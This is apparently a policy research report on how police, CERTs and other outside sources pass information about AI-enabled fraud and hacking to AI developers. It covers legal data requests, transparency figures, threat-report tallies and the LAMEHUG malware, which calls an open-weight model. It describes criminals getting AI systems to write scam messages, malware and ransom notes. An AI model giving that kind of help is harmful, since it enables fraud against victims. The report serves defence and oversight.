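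The police made the tests realistic. A researcher who has never investigated a romance scam might test whether a chatbot will write a love letter, but the scammer's real difficulty is keeping a false identity consistent for three months. An officer can correct that in a workshop without revealing anything about a victim or a live case, which avoids most of the confidentiality problems that delay other kinds of sharing.

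Avoiding them means losing nearly all the detail. The companies can't use this study to ban anyone or to learn which of their products real offenders prefer. The route is also slow, and it does nothing about the modified open-weight models.

Mai and colleagues don't say whether they sent their results to the five companies. The companies could easily have read the published paper, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) may have briefed them privately. AISI says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. The study therefore shows that police knowledge reached a test of the developers' models, but not that any developer changed anything as a result.

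### A ranking of security priorities

Security specialists also think information about AI threats is poorly shared. *AI Security Priorities*, the research agenda that proposes an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for frontier AI, ranked "information and incident sharing" second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among its priorities for the field.

The ranking came from a small group. The researchers invited 30 people to initial interviews and spoke to five. They then held a workshop with 14 experts, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, who rated possible projects for importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers searched for existing work on each one. They calculated cost-effectiveness as:

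cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

The second and sixth places belong to different projects, which the researchers merged with a third after the scoring:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share intelligence on relevant threats with AI labs | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Better structures for sharing across industry and government, such as an ISAC for AI | 37.89 | 0.08 |
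| Recommended protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

The experts thought it most important that governments tell AI labs what they know, but this scored poorly on cost-effectiveness. Writing recommendations for how organisations should share information about incidents, which ranked sixth, is cheaper but only helps if organisations follow them.

The exact ranks don't mean much. Before averaging, the researchers converted the ratings to a scale on which a 5 counted as 100 and a 4 as 10, so one changed rating could move an average by more than six points. If one expert had given intelligence sharing a 4 instead of a 5, it would have fallen from second place to fifth. It would still have been near the top of the 68 projects, and the experts disagreed about it less than about most of the others.

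A bigger problem is that the experts were mostly thinking about different threats. The second-ranked project was listed under government support for the security of AI labs, which are worried about spies stealing their models. The agenda does include misuse of AI products among the threats organisations should share information about. But the participants' listed expertise was in cybersecurity, AI policy and national security, and a panel of bank fraud investigators might have produced a different list. The researchers also acknowledge that they couldn't count confidential projects, so some of the sharing they found missing may already happen in private.

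### Evidence from outside the UK

There is less evidence from police in other countries. The CETaS team interviewed some people in Europe and recommended a working group on AI-enabled crime at Europol, the EU's police agency, which suggests they saw a need for more coordination there. In Australia, federal police deputy commissioner Ian McCartney has called for more cooperation with universities, according to California Insider's *Law enforcement agencies need to improve AI literacy to handle crime*. That could improve police knowledge of AI, but AI companies would not necessarily hear about any crimes as a result.

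The Stack also reports a survey of law enforcement agencies around the world by Cognyte, a software company. In it, 55% named chatbots as the main technology that criminals use to boost crime, and 38% named deepfake video and audio. These are opinions, which investigators may have based as much on the news as on their cases. In the FBI's complaint figures, by contrast, phishing has one of the lowest AI shares. Police may suspect chatbots in many cases where the victim noticed no sign of AI.

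Some practitioners' knowledge reaches AI companies without going through the police. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting scams, in which criminals build a relationship with someone over weeks before taking their money. They also compared how well an AI agent and a human operator won people's trust over seven days of messages. They found that commercial chatbots' safeguards failed to detect this kind of use, and they reported the weakness to all the major vendors.

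These researchers needed only a well-documented problem and the companies' contact details, not a taskforce or sharing centre. A police force could likewise report a general weakness that its officers had noticed. Sending the chat logs and account names that would let a company act against a particular offender would be harder, because those are usually part of an open investigation.

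## Police demands for user data

Police name particular accounts to AI companies when they seek records about them through legal process, meaning a subpoena, court order or warrant that obliges a company to hand over user data. This is one of the few channels from police to developers that outsiders can count, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish how many government requests they receive. OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026.

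Police make these requests to get information from the company, and anything the company learns from the police is incidental. What it learns depends a good deal on the kind of request.

### What each request tells the company

In the US, the Stored Communications Act determines what police need to obtain each category of data, ranging from a subpoena, the least demanding requirement, to a warrant, the most demanding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

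A subpoena is the easiest to get, because it usually doesn't need a judge's approval. OpenAI will answer one with "non-content" data, such as the user's name, email address, payment details and transaction history. OpenAI learns from the subpoena which account interests the police, which agency is asking and what period the investigation covers. It may not learn why the police want the data, because its policy doesn't require a US request to state the suspected crime or how the suspect used ChatGPT.

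OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over prompts, files or the model's answers. To get a warrant, police have to describe the crime to a judge in a sworn statement, in enough detail to show probable cause. The court keeps that statement, often under seal, and the company usually gets only the warrant and a list of the records wanted. OpenAI might learn that the case is about wire fraud but not that the suspect used ChatGPT to pose as a widowed engineer. It could find that out by reading the chats it already holds.

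Police can also send a preservation request, which asks the company to keep an account's data while they obtain legal process. OpenAI keeps the data for up to 90 days and will extend this by another 90. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) notes that these requests override the "delete" button and temporary-chat settings. A preservation request may contain little more than an account name, but it arrives before police have a warrant, so it could be the earliest warning a developer gets.

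In an emergency, police can ask for data without legal process. OpenAI will consider such a request only if someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The officer has to describe the emergency, say why there is no time for legal process and explain how the data would help. OpenAI asks for a fuller explanation here than in any other type of request. But emergency requests are the rarest type, and an ordinary fraud would hardly ever justify one.

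Anthropic asks for slightly more in routine cases. Its *Law Enforcement Requests* page tells officers to describe the inquiry and the type of matter. One officer might write "romance scam, suspect used Claude to write the messages" and another just "fraud". If the page also asked how the suspect used Claude, officers could answer in a minute, and their requests would be much more useful to the people who maintain Claude's safeguards.

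Demands for user data take longer for many foreign police forces. OpenAI's US company accepts some foreign demands directly, but others must go through treaties or similar arrangements between governments. Its Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so a German detective investigating a German user normally needs help from the Irish authorities.

### How many requests the companies receive

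OpenAI's reports and its transparency page give these figures:

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 37 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The table has no row for January to June 2025, but the latest total, from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, is 11 times the total for the second half of 2024. Content requests made up 18% of the total in both periods.

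In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests, 83% of content requests and only one of the ten emergency requests. It doesn't say why the others failed. In the second half of 2024, it disclosed data for 75% of non-content requests and 77% of content requests, and in the first half of that year for 18 of 29 non-content requests and 6 of 8 content requests. An unsuccessful request can still be a signal, because the company has seen the account name.

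Anthropic receives far fewer requests. It had one non-content request to Anthropic in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic reported none of any kind in the first half of 2025. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported:

| Type of request | Requests | Accounts | Requests where Anthropic provided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Content | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
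| Preservation | 7 | 29 | Not applicable |

Those were still the latest figures when Anthropic updated its transparency hub on July 23, 2026. The requests covered at most 92 accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, so police demands could explain almost none of its bans, even if every account they covered was banned. The demands could still be important despite their small number, because police have usually done some work on a case before they ask for records, and they may know of a victim the company doesn't know about.

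Google is harder to assess because it doesn't seem to publish a separate count of government requests for data from its Gemini chatbot. In 2020 it began publishing separate counts of requests for its business customers' cloud and office data, but demands for Gemini chats are presumably included in a much larger total.

The counts for both OpenAI and Anthropic leave out US national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported "0-249" of these demands for the second half of 2025. The counts also leave out information the companies volunteer. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

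### Why the counts don't measure AI-enabled crime

People tell chatbots a great deal, so a chat log can be good evidence about a crime that didn't involve AI. In the prosecution over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, the US government alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. If he did, the question might help to show what he was thinking. The Congressional Research Service also mentions cases of vandalism, fraud and child exploitation in which investigators sought or used chat histories.

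In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026). Such records could help prosecutors show what a defendant knew, whether or not he used ChatGPT to deceive investors. OpenAI would count the warrant as one content request either way.

The counts also miss some AI-enabled crimes. In the vandalism case, the suspect let police read his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, so they seemingly had no need to request them from OpenAI. Nobody's figures include a scammer who runs an open-weight model on his own laptop.

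The growth in requests could reflect more criminal use of ChatGPT, but general use is growing too, and investigators are learning that the records exist. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) predicted that requests would increase once agencies saw that OpenAI could supply useful data and would comply. One investigation can also produce several requests, such as a subpoena to identify an account's owner and then a warrant for the chats.

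OpenAI receives hundreds of government requests for user data every six months, while the FBI receives about a million online crime complaints a year. These counts show a difference in scale, but they cover different crimes, countries and periods, so they can't be used to calculate the share of complaints that lead to a request.

### Finding an account from its prompts

Police may know what someone typed into a chatbot without knowing who typed it. Even then, investigators have found a way to meet OpenAI's requirement that a request unambiguously identify the account.

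A US Homeland Security agent was chatting undercover with the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web and knew only his username. The man mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers, including a prompt about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025 the government obtained a warrant that identified the account by that prompt, its approximate date and two of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI apparently returned a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn cites a report that this was the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's user data, and notes that earlier ones might still be under seal.

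The prompts had nothing to do with the man's crimes, so OpenAI learned nothing from this warrant about how offenders misuse ChatGPT. It could learn a lot if police used the same method in a fraud case. If a victim had kept a long and unusual letter from a scammer, a warrant quoting the letter might let OpenAI find the account that generated it. OpenAI's staff would then have both the prompt that got past the safeguards and the text the victim received.

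This would work less often than the Sherlock Holmes case suggests. A victim has the scammer's message but not the prompt, and the scammer may have edited or translated the AI's output before sending it. A phrase like "Good morning, my dear" would also match a huge number of chats. It is unclear how well OpenAI can search its stored conversations, or how far back.

Warrants that match many people raise a more serious problem, because they expose the chats of users whom nobody suspects. Google faced this problem with geofence warrants, which cover everyone whose phone was near a certain place at a certain time. According to *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026), these warrants grew to over a quarter of the US warrants Google received, and Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. The Supreme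 Court ruled on a geofence warrant in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Its decision doesn't mention AI, but Suarez and Mieczkowski think it weakens the argument that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system.

If AI companies follow Google and stop storing chats in a searchable form, they will protect their users but lose their own means of investigating abuse. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it can't read users' conversations with its AI (Christakis). Police could still give Meta the name of a scammer who used that mode, but Meta couldn't read his chats to see how he had used its model. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion in which privacy specialists and companies recognised this trade-off between keeping less data and using data for safety.

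### Do the safeguards staff find out?

A police demand is likely to go first to a legal or compliance team. It can lead to a change in safeguards only if that team tells the people who ban accounts or adjust classifiers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies on government requests do not specify whether staff may share this information internally. They cover what the company will give the police, what the police must provide and when the company will tell the user.

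Anthropic's other documents appear to allow its legal team to forward information from police requests. Its privacy terms let the company use personal data to investigate fraud, abuse and criminal activity. Its transparency hub says the company may warn, suspend or ban a user if it learns of a violation, and doesn't restrict how it learns of one, so a subpoena would seem to count. But permission to use personal data isn't evidence that the legal team forwards anything, and a company could reasonably decide to keep police requests within a small group.

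An AI developer would have good reasons to be careful about banning users whose records police subpoena. Police also request the records of witnesses and victims, so a subpoena doesn't prove that the account holder did anything wrong, and an automatic ban would punish some innocent people. A better rule would be for the legal team to refer the account to an investigator, who would decide based on the account's own activity.

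Nondisclosure orders can also limit who inside an AI company learns of a police demand. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to tell users about a government request unless the law prohibits it or an exception applies, such as an emergency. Police who don't want a suspect to know therefore have a strong reason to ask a court for a nondisclosure order. Under the Stored Communications Act, a court can forbid the company to notify "any other person" that the demand exists. The order is mainly meant to keep the suspect from finding out, and it would be odd to read it as banning every conversation between colleagues, but a cautious lawyer might still share the demand only with the employees needed to answer it.

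An order like this also makes it risky to act on the information. If OpenAI closes a scammer's account the day after a secret warrant arrives, he may guess why and destroy his other records. The police may well prefer that the account stay open for a while. The company could still adjust a classifier that applies to everyone, which reveals much less, or wait for the order to expire. But it couldn't safely warn another developer that the same man was probably using that developer's model too.

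Some demands never reach the developer. When police want data about one of Anthropic's business or API customers, Anthropic will generally ask them to contact that customer first. This makes sense for privacy, because the customer knows its users better. But if a scammer misuses a companion app built on Claude, the police may get everything they need from the app's maker, and Anthropic may never hear that its model was involved.

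OpenAI and Anthropic could help show whether police demands identify offenders they had missed, without revealing anything about a particular case. They could publish how many of the accounts named in these demands they had already banned, and how many they banned within the next six months. If they had already banned nearly all of them, the demands would add little, but if they had banned only a few, they would be missing chances to stop offenders when demands stayed with the legal team.

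## Where developers' published investigations began and what they changed

Without those figures, the best public evidence of how AI developers find offenders is in their threat reports, some of which explain what first led investigators to an account. The table below covers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published between August 2025 and September 2026, which describe 22 crime cases. The companies gave the origin of the lead in six cases, and none of those leads came from police or a CERT. Police could still have supplied the lead in some of the other 16.

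### The scam network in Poipet

The best-documented outside lead came from WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. After receiving it, OpenAI began investigating a scam network, which it exposed on July 31, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network was very likely in Cambodia, and probably in or around Poipet, a city that public reporting has repeatedly linked to scam compounds and human trafficking.

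The network ran several scams at once. Some workers posed as romantic partners and later suggested investing in cryptocurrency or gold. Others claimed to represent gambling sites and offered fake winnings, or pretended to be police officers collecting fines for serious crimes. They used ChatGPT to write and translate conversations on WhatsApp and Telegram, and to create images of passports, legal notices and trading screens.

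OpenAI divides scams like these into a "ping", a "zing" and a "sting". The ping is the first contact. The zing is an appeal to emotion. Here, the scammers used romantic language and promised "risk-free" returns and bonuses that were about to expire. They also told targets to keep the conversations secret. For the sting, they asked for a deposit, an activation fee or a fine, and then for a screenshot as proof of payment.

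The network also used ChatGPT for office work. Users wrote advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and work permits, and kept records of workers' debts, pay deductions and fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI couldn't establish what had happened to any particular person, but some of the people sending the scam messages may have been trafficking victims themselves.

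OpenAI banned the accounts, took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return, and gave technical indicators to other companies and "relevant authorities", which it doesn't name. It doesn't mention a new classifier or any change to its models. The scammers' messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets and that some victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

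OpenAI doesn't say what WhatsApp's lead contained. It may have been as little as a few phone numbers. WhatsApp would have known about accounts, groups and complaints from people who received the messages, while OpenAI had the scammers' drafts and staff records. Together they could see much more of the operation than either could alone. WhatsApp may also have heard about the network from police. If so, police information reached OpenAI through WhatsApp, but OpenAI's account doesn't show this.

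### Where the leads came from

The table covers four reports by OpenAI and two by Anthropic. The OpenAI reports are the July report on Poipet, the February 2026 report that includes the fake dating service for Indonesian men, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), which adds no crime cases because it describes only influence operations. The Anthropic reports are *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

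A case counts if it involved fraud, theft, extortion, malware or hacking, unless the details pointed to spying for a government. This rule leaves out, for example, two sets of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with campaigns against South Korean diplomatic missions and Taiwan's semiconductor industry. It also leaves out influence operations, surveillance, weapons, biology and the copying of AI models.

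An origin or a response counts only if the company states it for the specific case. "We discovered" doesn't count as an origin, because a tip could have prompted the discovery. A general assurance that the company strengthened its safeguards doesn't count as a response. "Sharing" means sending information to other companies, authorities or victims, not just publishing it.

| Report | Crime case | Number of cases | Stated origin of the lead | Stated response |
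|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Russian-speaking malware developers | 1 | Not stated | Ban, sharing |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Scam networks in Cambodia (two), Myanmar and Nigeria | 4 | Not stated | Ban |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Fake dating service; fake law firms | 2 | Not stated | Ban |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Scam network in Poipet | 1 | Another company | Ban, other change, sharing |
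| Anthropic, August 2025 | Data theft and extortion | 1 | Own detection | Ban, new classifier, sharing |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | North Korean remote workers | 1 | Public reports | Ban, other change |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Ransomware seller | 1 | Not stated | Ban, new detection method |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | North Korean fake job interviews | 1 | Own detection | Ban |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Russian-speaking malware developer | 1 | Own detection | Not stated |
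| Anthropic, August 2025 | Romance scam bot | 1 | Outside researcher | Not stated |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Profiling of hacking victims; stolen card shop; fake identity service | 3 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Affiliates of the ShinyHunters hacking group | 1 | Not stated | Ban, new detection method, sharing |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Deceptive dating apps | 1 | Not stated | Ban, sharing |
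| Anthropic, September 2026 | Hacker of hotel and AI companies; fake Claude reseller; political hacker | 3 | Not stated | Not stated |

The totals by origin are:

| Stated origin | Cases |
|---|---|
| Own detection | 3 |
| Outside researchers or public reports | 2 |
| Another company | 1 |
| Police or a CERT | 0 |
| Not stated | 16 |

Anthropic detected each of its three cases differently. It found the extortionist through "ad hoc threat hunting", in which investigators look for threats without waiting for an alarm. It found the Russian-speaking malware developer with Clio, a privacy-preserving tool that analyses how people use Claude. In the third case, a North Korean group that sends malware to software developers during fake job interviews opened four Claude accounts. Automated checks banned two of them before the group entered any prompts, and the group abandoned the other two.

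Even that third case probably depended on outsiders. The group used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic credits its automated checks and doesn't say that they matched the accounts against those reports, but it is hard to see how else the checks could have identified the group before it typed anything.

The outside leads concerned people who deceived others. Public reports alerted Anthropic to North Koreans who were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, and private intelligence partners helped it find more of their accounts. An independent researcher told Anthropic about a Telegram bot that wrote messages for romance scammers. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model". The third outside lead came from WhatsApp.

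The three leads from a developer's own detection all involved malware or hacking, and the three from outside all involved fraud. Six cases are too few to prove much, but the split makes sense because password-stealing code is often easier to recognize than a scammer's love letter, which looks like anyone else's.

The 16 unexplained cases might also have come mostly from the developers' own detection. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic states the origin of all nine influence operations it describes, and seven came from its own detection or investigations. The other two began with tips from OpenAI and from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. But influence operations are a poor guide to how crime investigations begin, because people who lose their savings often call their bank, while people who read a fake news article seldom report it to anyone.

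The same comparison shows that Anthropic has no general rule against revealing where its leads come from. OpenAI also credits other companies, naming WhatsApp in the Poipet case and Meta as the source of a lead on a Russian influence operation in Africa. Neither company explains why it gives the origin of some cases and not others. Anthropic also does not say how many investigations begin with its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners or open sources.

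### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic state that they banned accounts in 14 of the 22 cases. They report a new classifier or detection method in three cases, some other change in two, and sharing information in five. The other eight cases are all Anthropic's, and the company does not state its response to any of them individually. It very likely banned those accounts as well, at least in 2026, because it says in the September report that it disrupted every operation described there.

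The extortion case produced the most specific changes. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks, steal data and write ransom notes, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In response, Anthropic began developing a classifier for this type of activity and a second detection method for its routine enforcement. In the ransomware case, a seller in the UK charged $400 to $1,200 for malware that he apparently couldn't have written without Claude. Anthropic introduced new ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware.

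After the North Korean workers case, Anthropic improved its tools for collecting technical indicators from public and private sources and comparing them with activity on Claude. This is perhaps the most important change for police and banks, because it makes the information they send more useful. If a fraud team sends a list of 200 scammers' email addresses, a company with such a system can quickly check them all against its accounts, rather than relying on an employee to search by hand, who may not do it.

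Two of the 22 cases, the Poipet network and ShinyHunters, mention sharing information with authorities. In the ShinyHunters case, Anthropic also contacted other companies and the victims. The published crime cases contain evidence that developers send information to authorities, but no evidence that police or CERTs send developers the leads that start an investigation.

### The study of 832 hackers' accounts

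Besides building a new classifier in response to a single case, a developer can look for patterns across hundreds of bans. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic identified the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team, but the paper doesn't report how many of those investigations began with a tip.

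The researchers worked from a summary of what each user had done. They matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods, and recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 that combined the threat the user seemed to pose, how much Claude contributed, and the harm that resulted or could have resulted.

The share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think hackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they say better detection may explain some of the rise. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the accounts are not a random sample of hackers, or even of banned hackers.

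Most of the users were preparing for attacks. About two-thirds (560) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, or getting from one hacked computer to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, versus 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that gap may be built into the score, since someone already moving around a victim's network can presumably do more harm. Risk was only weakly related to technical skill and to the number of techniques a user tried.

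A classifier designed to look for experts, or for people who tried many techniques, would miss some of the most dangerous users. Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and expanded its probes, another kind of detector, to cover the behaviour the study linked to high risk. It is also developing ways to detect attacks in which an AI agent carries out many steps by itself. The study gives no figures for how many more attackers the new detection catches.

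Verizon, the US telecoms company, included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches, so security teams elsewhere can use them. The study is the best public evidence that knowledge about many offenders can change a developer's safeguards. But that knowledge came from Anthropic's own records of what people typed. With police records as well, the researchers could have learned which of the 832 users had hurt someone.

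### Google's inside view of break-ins

Google has an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic because it employs both incident responders and the people who develop the Gemini models. It owns Mandiant, a security firm that companies call in after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on Mandiant's investigations, Gemini and the group's own research. A Mandiant analyst who finds signs of Gemini in an attack could tell the Gemini team without contacting another company, if the client's contract allows it.

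It is unclear how often this happens. Google says the group found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, a way to attack a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, and believes the exploit was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its "proactive counter discovery" may have prevented that. This appears to be another case that a company detected itself, though doing so involved more than reading prompts.

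Google describes its responses in broad terms. It disables malicious accounts and uses classifiers and protections within the models. In February, Google (2026) reported that it had strengthened its security controls and the Gemini models against misuse. These summaries don't link any particular improvement to something Mandiant learned from a victim.

### Whether developers need outside signals

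An AI developer could argue that it doesn't need much help from police, because it sees misuse before they do. A criminal has to ask for a fake passport or malware before using it on a victim. Samples of the Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Police would have needed a victim, a complaint and somebody able to examine the computer, and by then Anthropic could have closed the account.

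However, a developer can have the evidence for weeks without noticing it. A political hacker who attacked European parties and news organisations in spring 2026 ran his campaign for a month using other people's access to Claude. The romance scam bot already had thousands of users when the independent researcher reported it. Anthropic had presumably processed many of its messages by then, but nobody at the company seems to have realised what they were for.

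The deceptive dating apps show why this happens. A studio in China built more than 20 of them and advertised the service as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas running on Claude, and they talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio hired real people for what Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls. Customers had to buy coins to keep messaging after using up their quota.

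The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the payments "were visible from inside any exchange". A bank with a dozen complaints about the same app could have told Anthropic about both. Even if the bank knew nothing about Claude, an investigator at Anthropic could have searched for customers connected with the app's name or web domain.

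Developers can also miss crimes committed with stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use an AI model. Criminals search websites, apps and public code for these keys. When they use one, the developer sees the activity under the name of the customer who owns it. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An incident responder dealing with such a theft may know before the developer does that criminals have the key, and could report it in one email.

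Even when a developer recognises a scam, it sees the prompts but not the outcome. OpenAI had trouble verifying losses from the fake dating service and the fake law firms, as it had with the Poipet network. The scammers' own figures are poor evidence, since a worker might exaggerate to please a supervisor. A gang that has stolen $5 million and one that has stolen nothing could send ChatGPT almost identical requests, and a company that can't tell them apart may assign its investigators to the wrong one.

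Guru and colleagues had to design their risk score around this problem. Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. They add the parts of their score instead. Otherwise a person who had clearly built working malware would score zero if Anthropic had no evidence that anyone had used it. This is a sensible way to deal with missing information, but it would be better to have the information, such as a police report about an infected hospital.

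Developers do learn something from potential victims, many of whom ask a chatbot for advice. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers were using it to commit them. For every scam operation in that report, OpenAI had seen ChatGPT help someone recognise the scam. But victims who trust the scammer completely have no reason to ask whether a message is a scam, and they may lose the most.

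OpenAI also saw one scam from the victim's side by chance, when a network in Cambodia that was sending bulk text messages to US phone numbers happened to text an OpenAI investigator. The message led to a WhatsApp group in which about six accounts discussed investments, with one posing as an expert and the others as investors of varying experience. OpenAI could see in ChatGPT that the scammers had translated the entire discussion from Chinese in a single block, which showed that it was scripted. Police and banks collect evidence like that text message every day, so a developer that received it regularly wouldn't have to rely on chance.

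The argument that developers see misuse first is therefore fairly strong for malware but much weaker for fraud, where the prompts often look innocent. The missing information can come from sources other than police. In the cases with a stated origin, it came from a messaging service, a researcher and public reports, and a technology company can usually pass on a phone number with less paperwork than a detective can. Police can help more after the first lead, when a developer wants to know who lost money, how much, and whether the fraud stopped after the ban.

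Developers can also alert one another, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the influence operation, and they can exchange information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This helps when an offender uses several companies' models. The dating app studio used Claude for conversation, a second model to suggest replies for its human workers and a third to edit profile pictures. Anthropic told the other providers. But even if all three developers share what they have, they still have only the prompts sent to their models, and not the customer's credit card statement.

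### The cases that companies don't publish

The tally can't show what share of developers' investigations start with police, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". The report describes only five crime cases, from a period when the company banned millions of accounts.

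This choice may well hide police leads in particular. Suppose a detective tells Anthropic about a man who used Claude to write ordinary romance scam messages, and the company bans him. The case is neither notable nor novel, so it wouldn't appear in the report, even if Anthropic handled 500 like it. An unusual hacking campaign that the company's own investigators uncovered would be much more likely to appear.

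An open investigation or a nondisclosure order may prevent developers from naming police as a source. Developers also have a commercial reason to emphasise their own detection, which makes their products look well guarded, so they may give outsiders too little credit.

OpenAI and Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty without naming anyone. Each could publish a yearly count of its crime investigations by origin, with one category for police and CERTs, and state how many in each category led to a ban or a changed safeguard. If 30 of 400 investigations had begun with a police tip, a suspect could not tell from those numbers whether his was one of them.

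## Three cases followed from the incident to the company

OpenAI and Anthropic choose which investigations to publish. An outsider can avoid relying on that selection by starting with an incident that a CERT, the police or the press made public, then looking for what reached an AI company and what the company did about it. Three incidents have enough of a public record to try this: an attack on Ukrainian government agencies, a scam by fake lawyers in the US and a school shooting in Canada.

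### LAMEHUG

On July 10, 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned of malicious emails to several government agencies. The emails looked like official letters from a ministry and carried new malware called LAMEHUG, according to Cybersecurity Help's *APT28 targets Ukrainian defense sector using AI-powered Lamehug malware*. CERT-UA made the attack public on July 17 and attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia.

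LAMEHUG steals information from the computers it infects. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) calls it the first known malware to build a large language model into the attack itself. The program sends built-in instructions, written in ordinary language, to the model and runs the commands it gets back. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. LAMEHUG reached it through the model host Hugging Face.

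This was probably spying for a government, so it wouldn't have counted as a crime case in the tally of developers' threat reports. It is still worth following because investigators identified both the model and the host within about a week, which they can rarely do in fraud cases. They could do so here because malware that calls a model has to contain the model's name and the address of the service.

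The malware also needed access tokens. The security company Cato Networks, which later analysed LAMEHUG, found that the attackers had used about 270 Hugging Face tokens, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attackers may have had far fewer than 270 accounts, since one customer can create several tokens, and they may have stolen some tokens from honest users. Hugging Face could presumably look up the account behind each token and determine whether the token was stolen.

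Reporting only some of the tokens is nearly useless because there are so many. If a CERT finds three tokens in one copy of the malware and the host revokes only those, the attackers still have more than 260. The written instructions inside LAMEHUG might be a better lead, because Hugging Face could search for every account that sent the same text if it keeps customers' requests long enough.

Hugging Face can revoke tokens quickly. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reported that after someone gained unauthorised access to part of the company's platform in 2024, it immediately revoked the tokens it believed the intruder had seen and emailed their owners.

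The public record therefore covers the first four of the eight steps from crime to safeguard: someone noticed the attack, recognised the AI, identified the model and host, and recorded these details. It is unclear whether CERT-UA or Cato sent the tokens to Hugging Face, whether Hugging Face revoked them, or whether anyone contacted Alibaba. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1220* credits CERT-UA and Cato's research team with reporting the malware, but they could have published their findings without sending them to a company that could act on them.

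CERT-UA announced the malware a week after discovering it, which left enough time for a private warning. If it sent one, it may have seen no reason to say so. Hugging Face could settle the question by publishing when it revoked the tokens and who reported them. This would tell the attackers little, since they would have noticed when their tokens stopped working.

### Who can act on an open-weight model

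The company that developed an open-weight model is often the wrong one to contact about its misuse. The right one depends on where the offender runs the model:

| Where the model runs | Who could see the prompts | Who could cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer |
| Another host's service, as with LAMEHUG | That host | That host |
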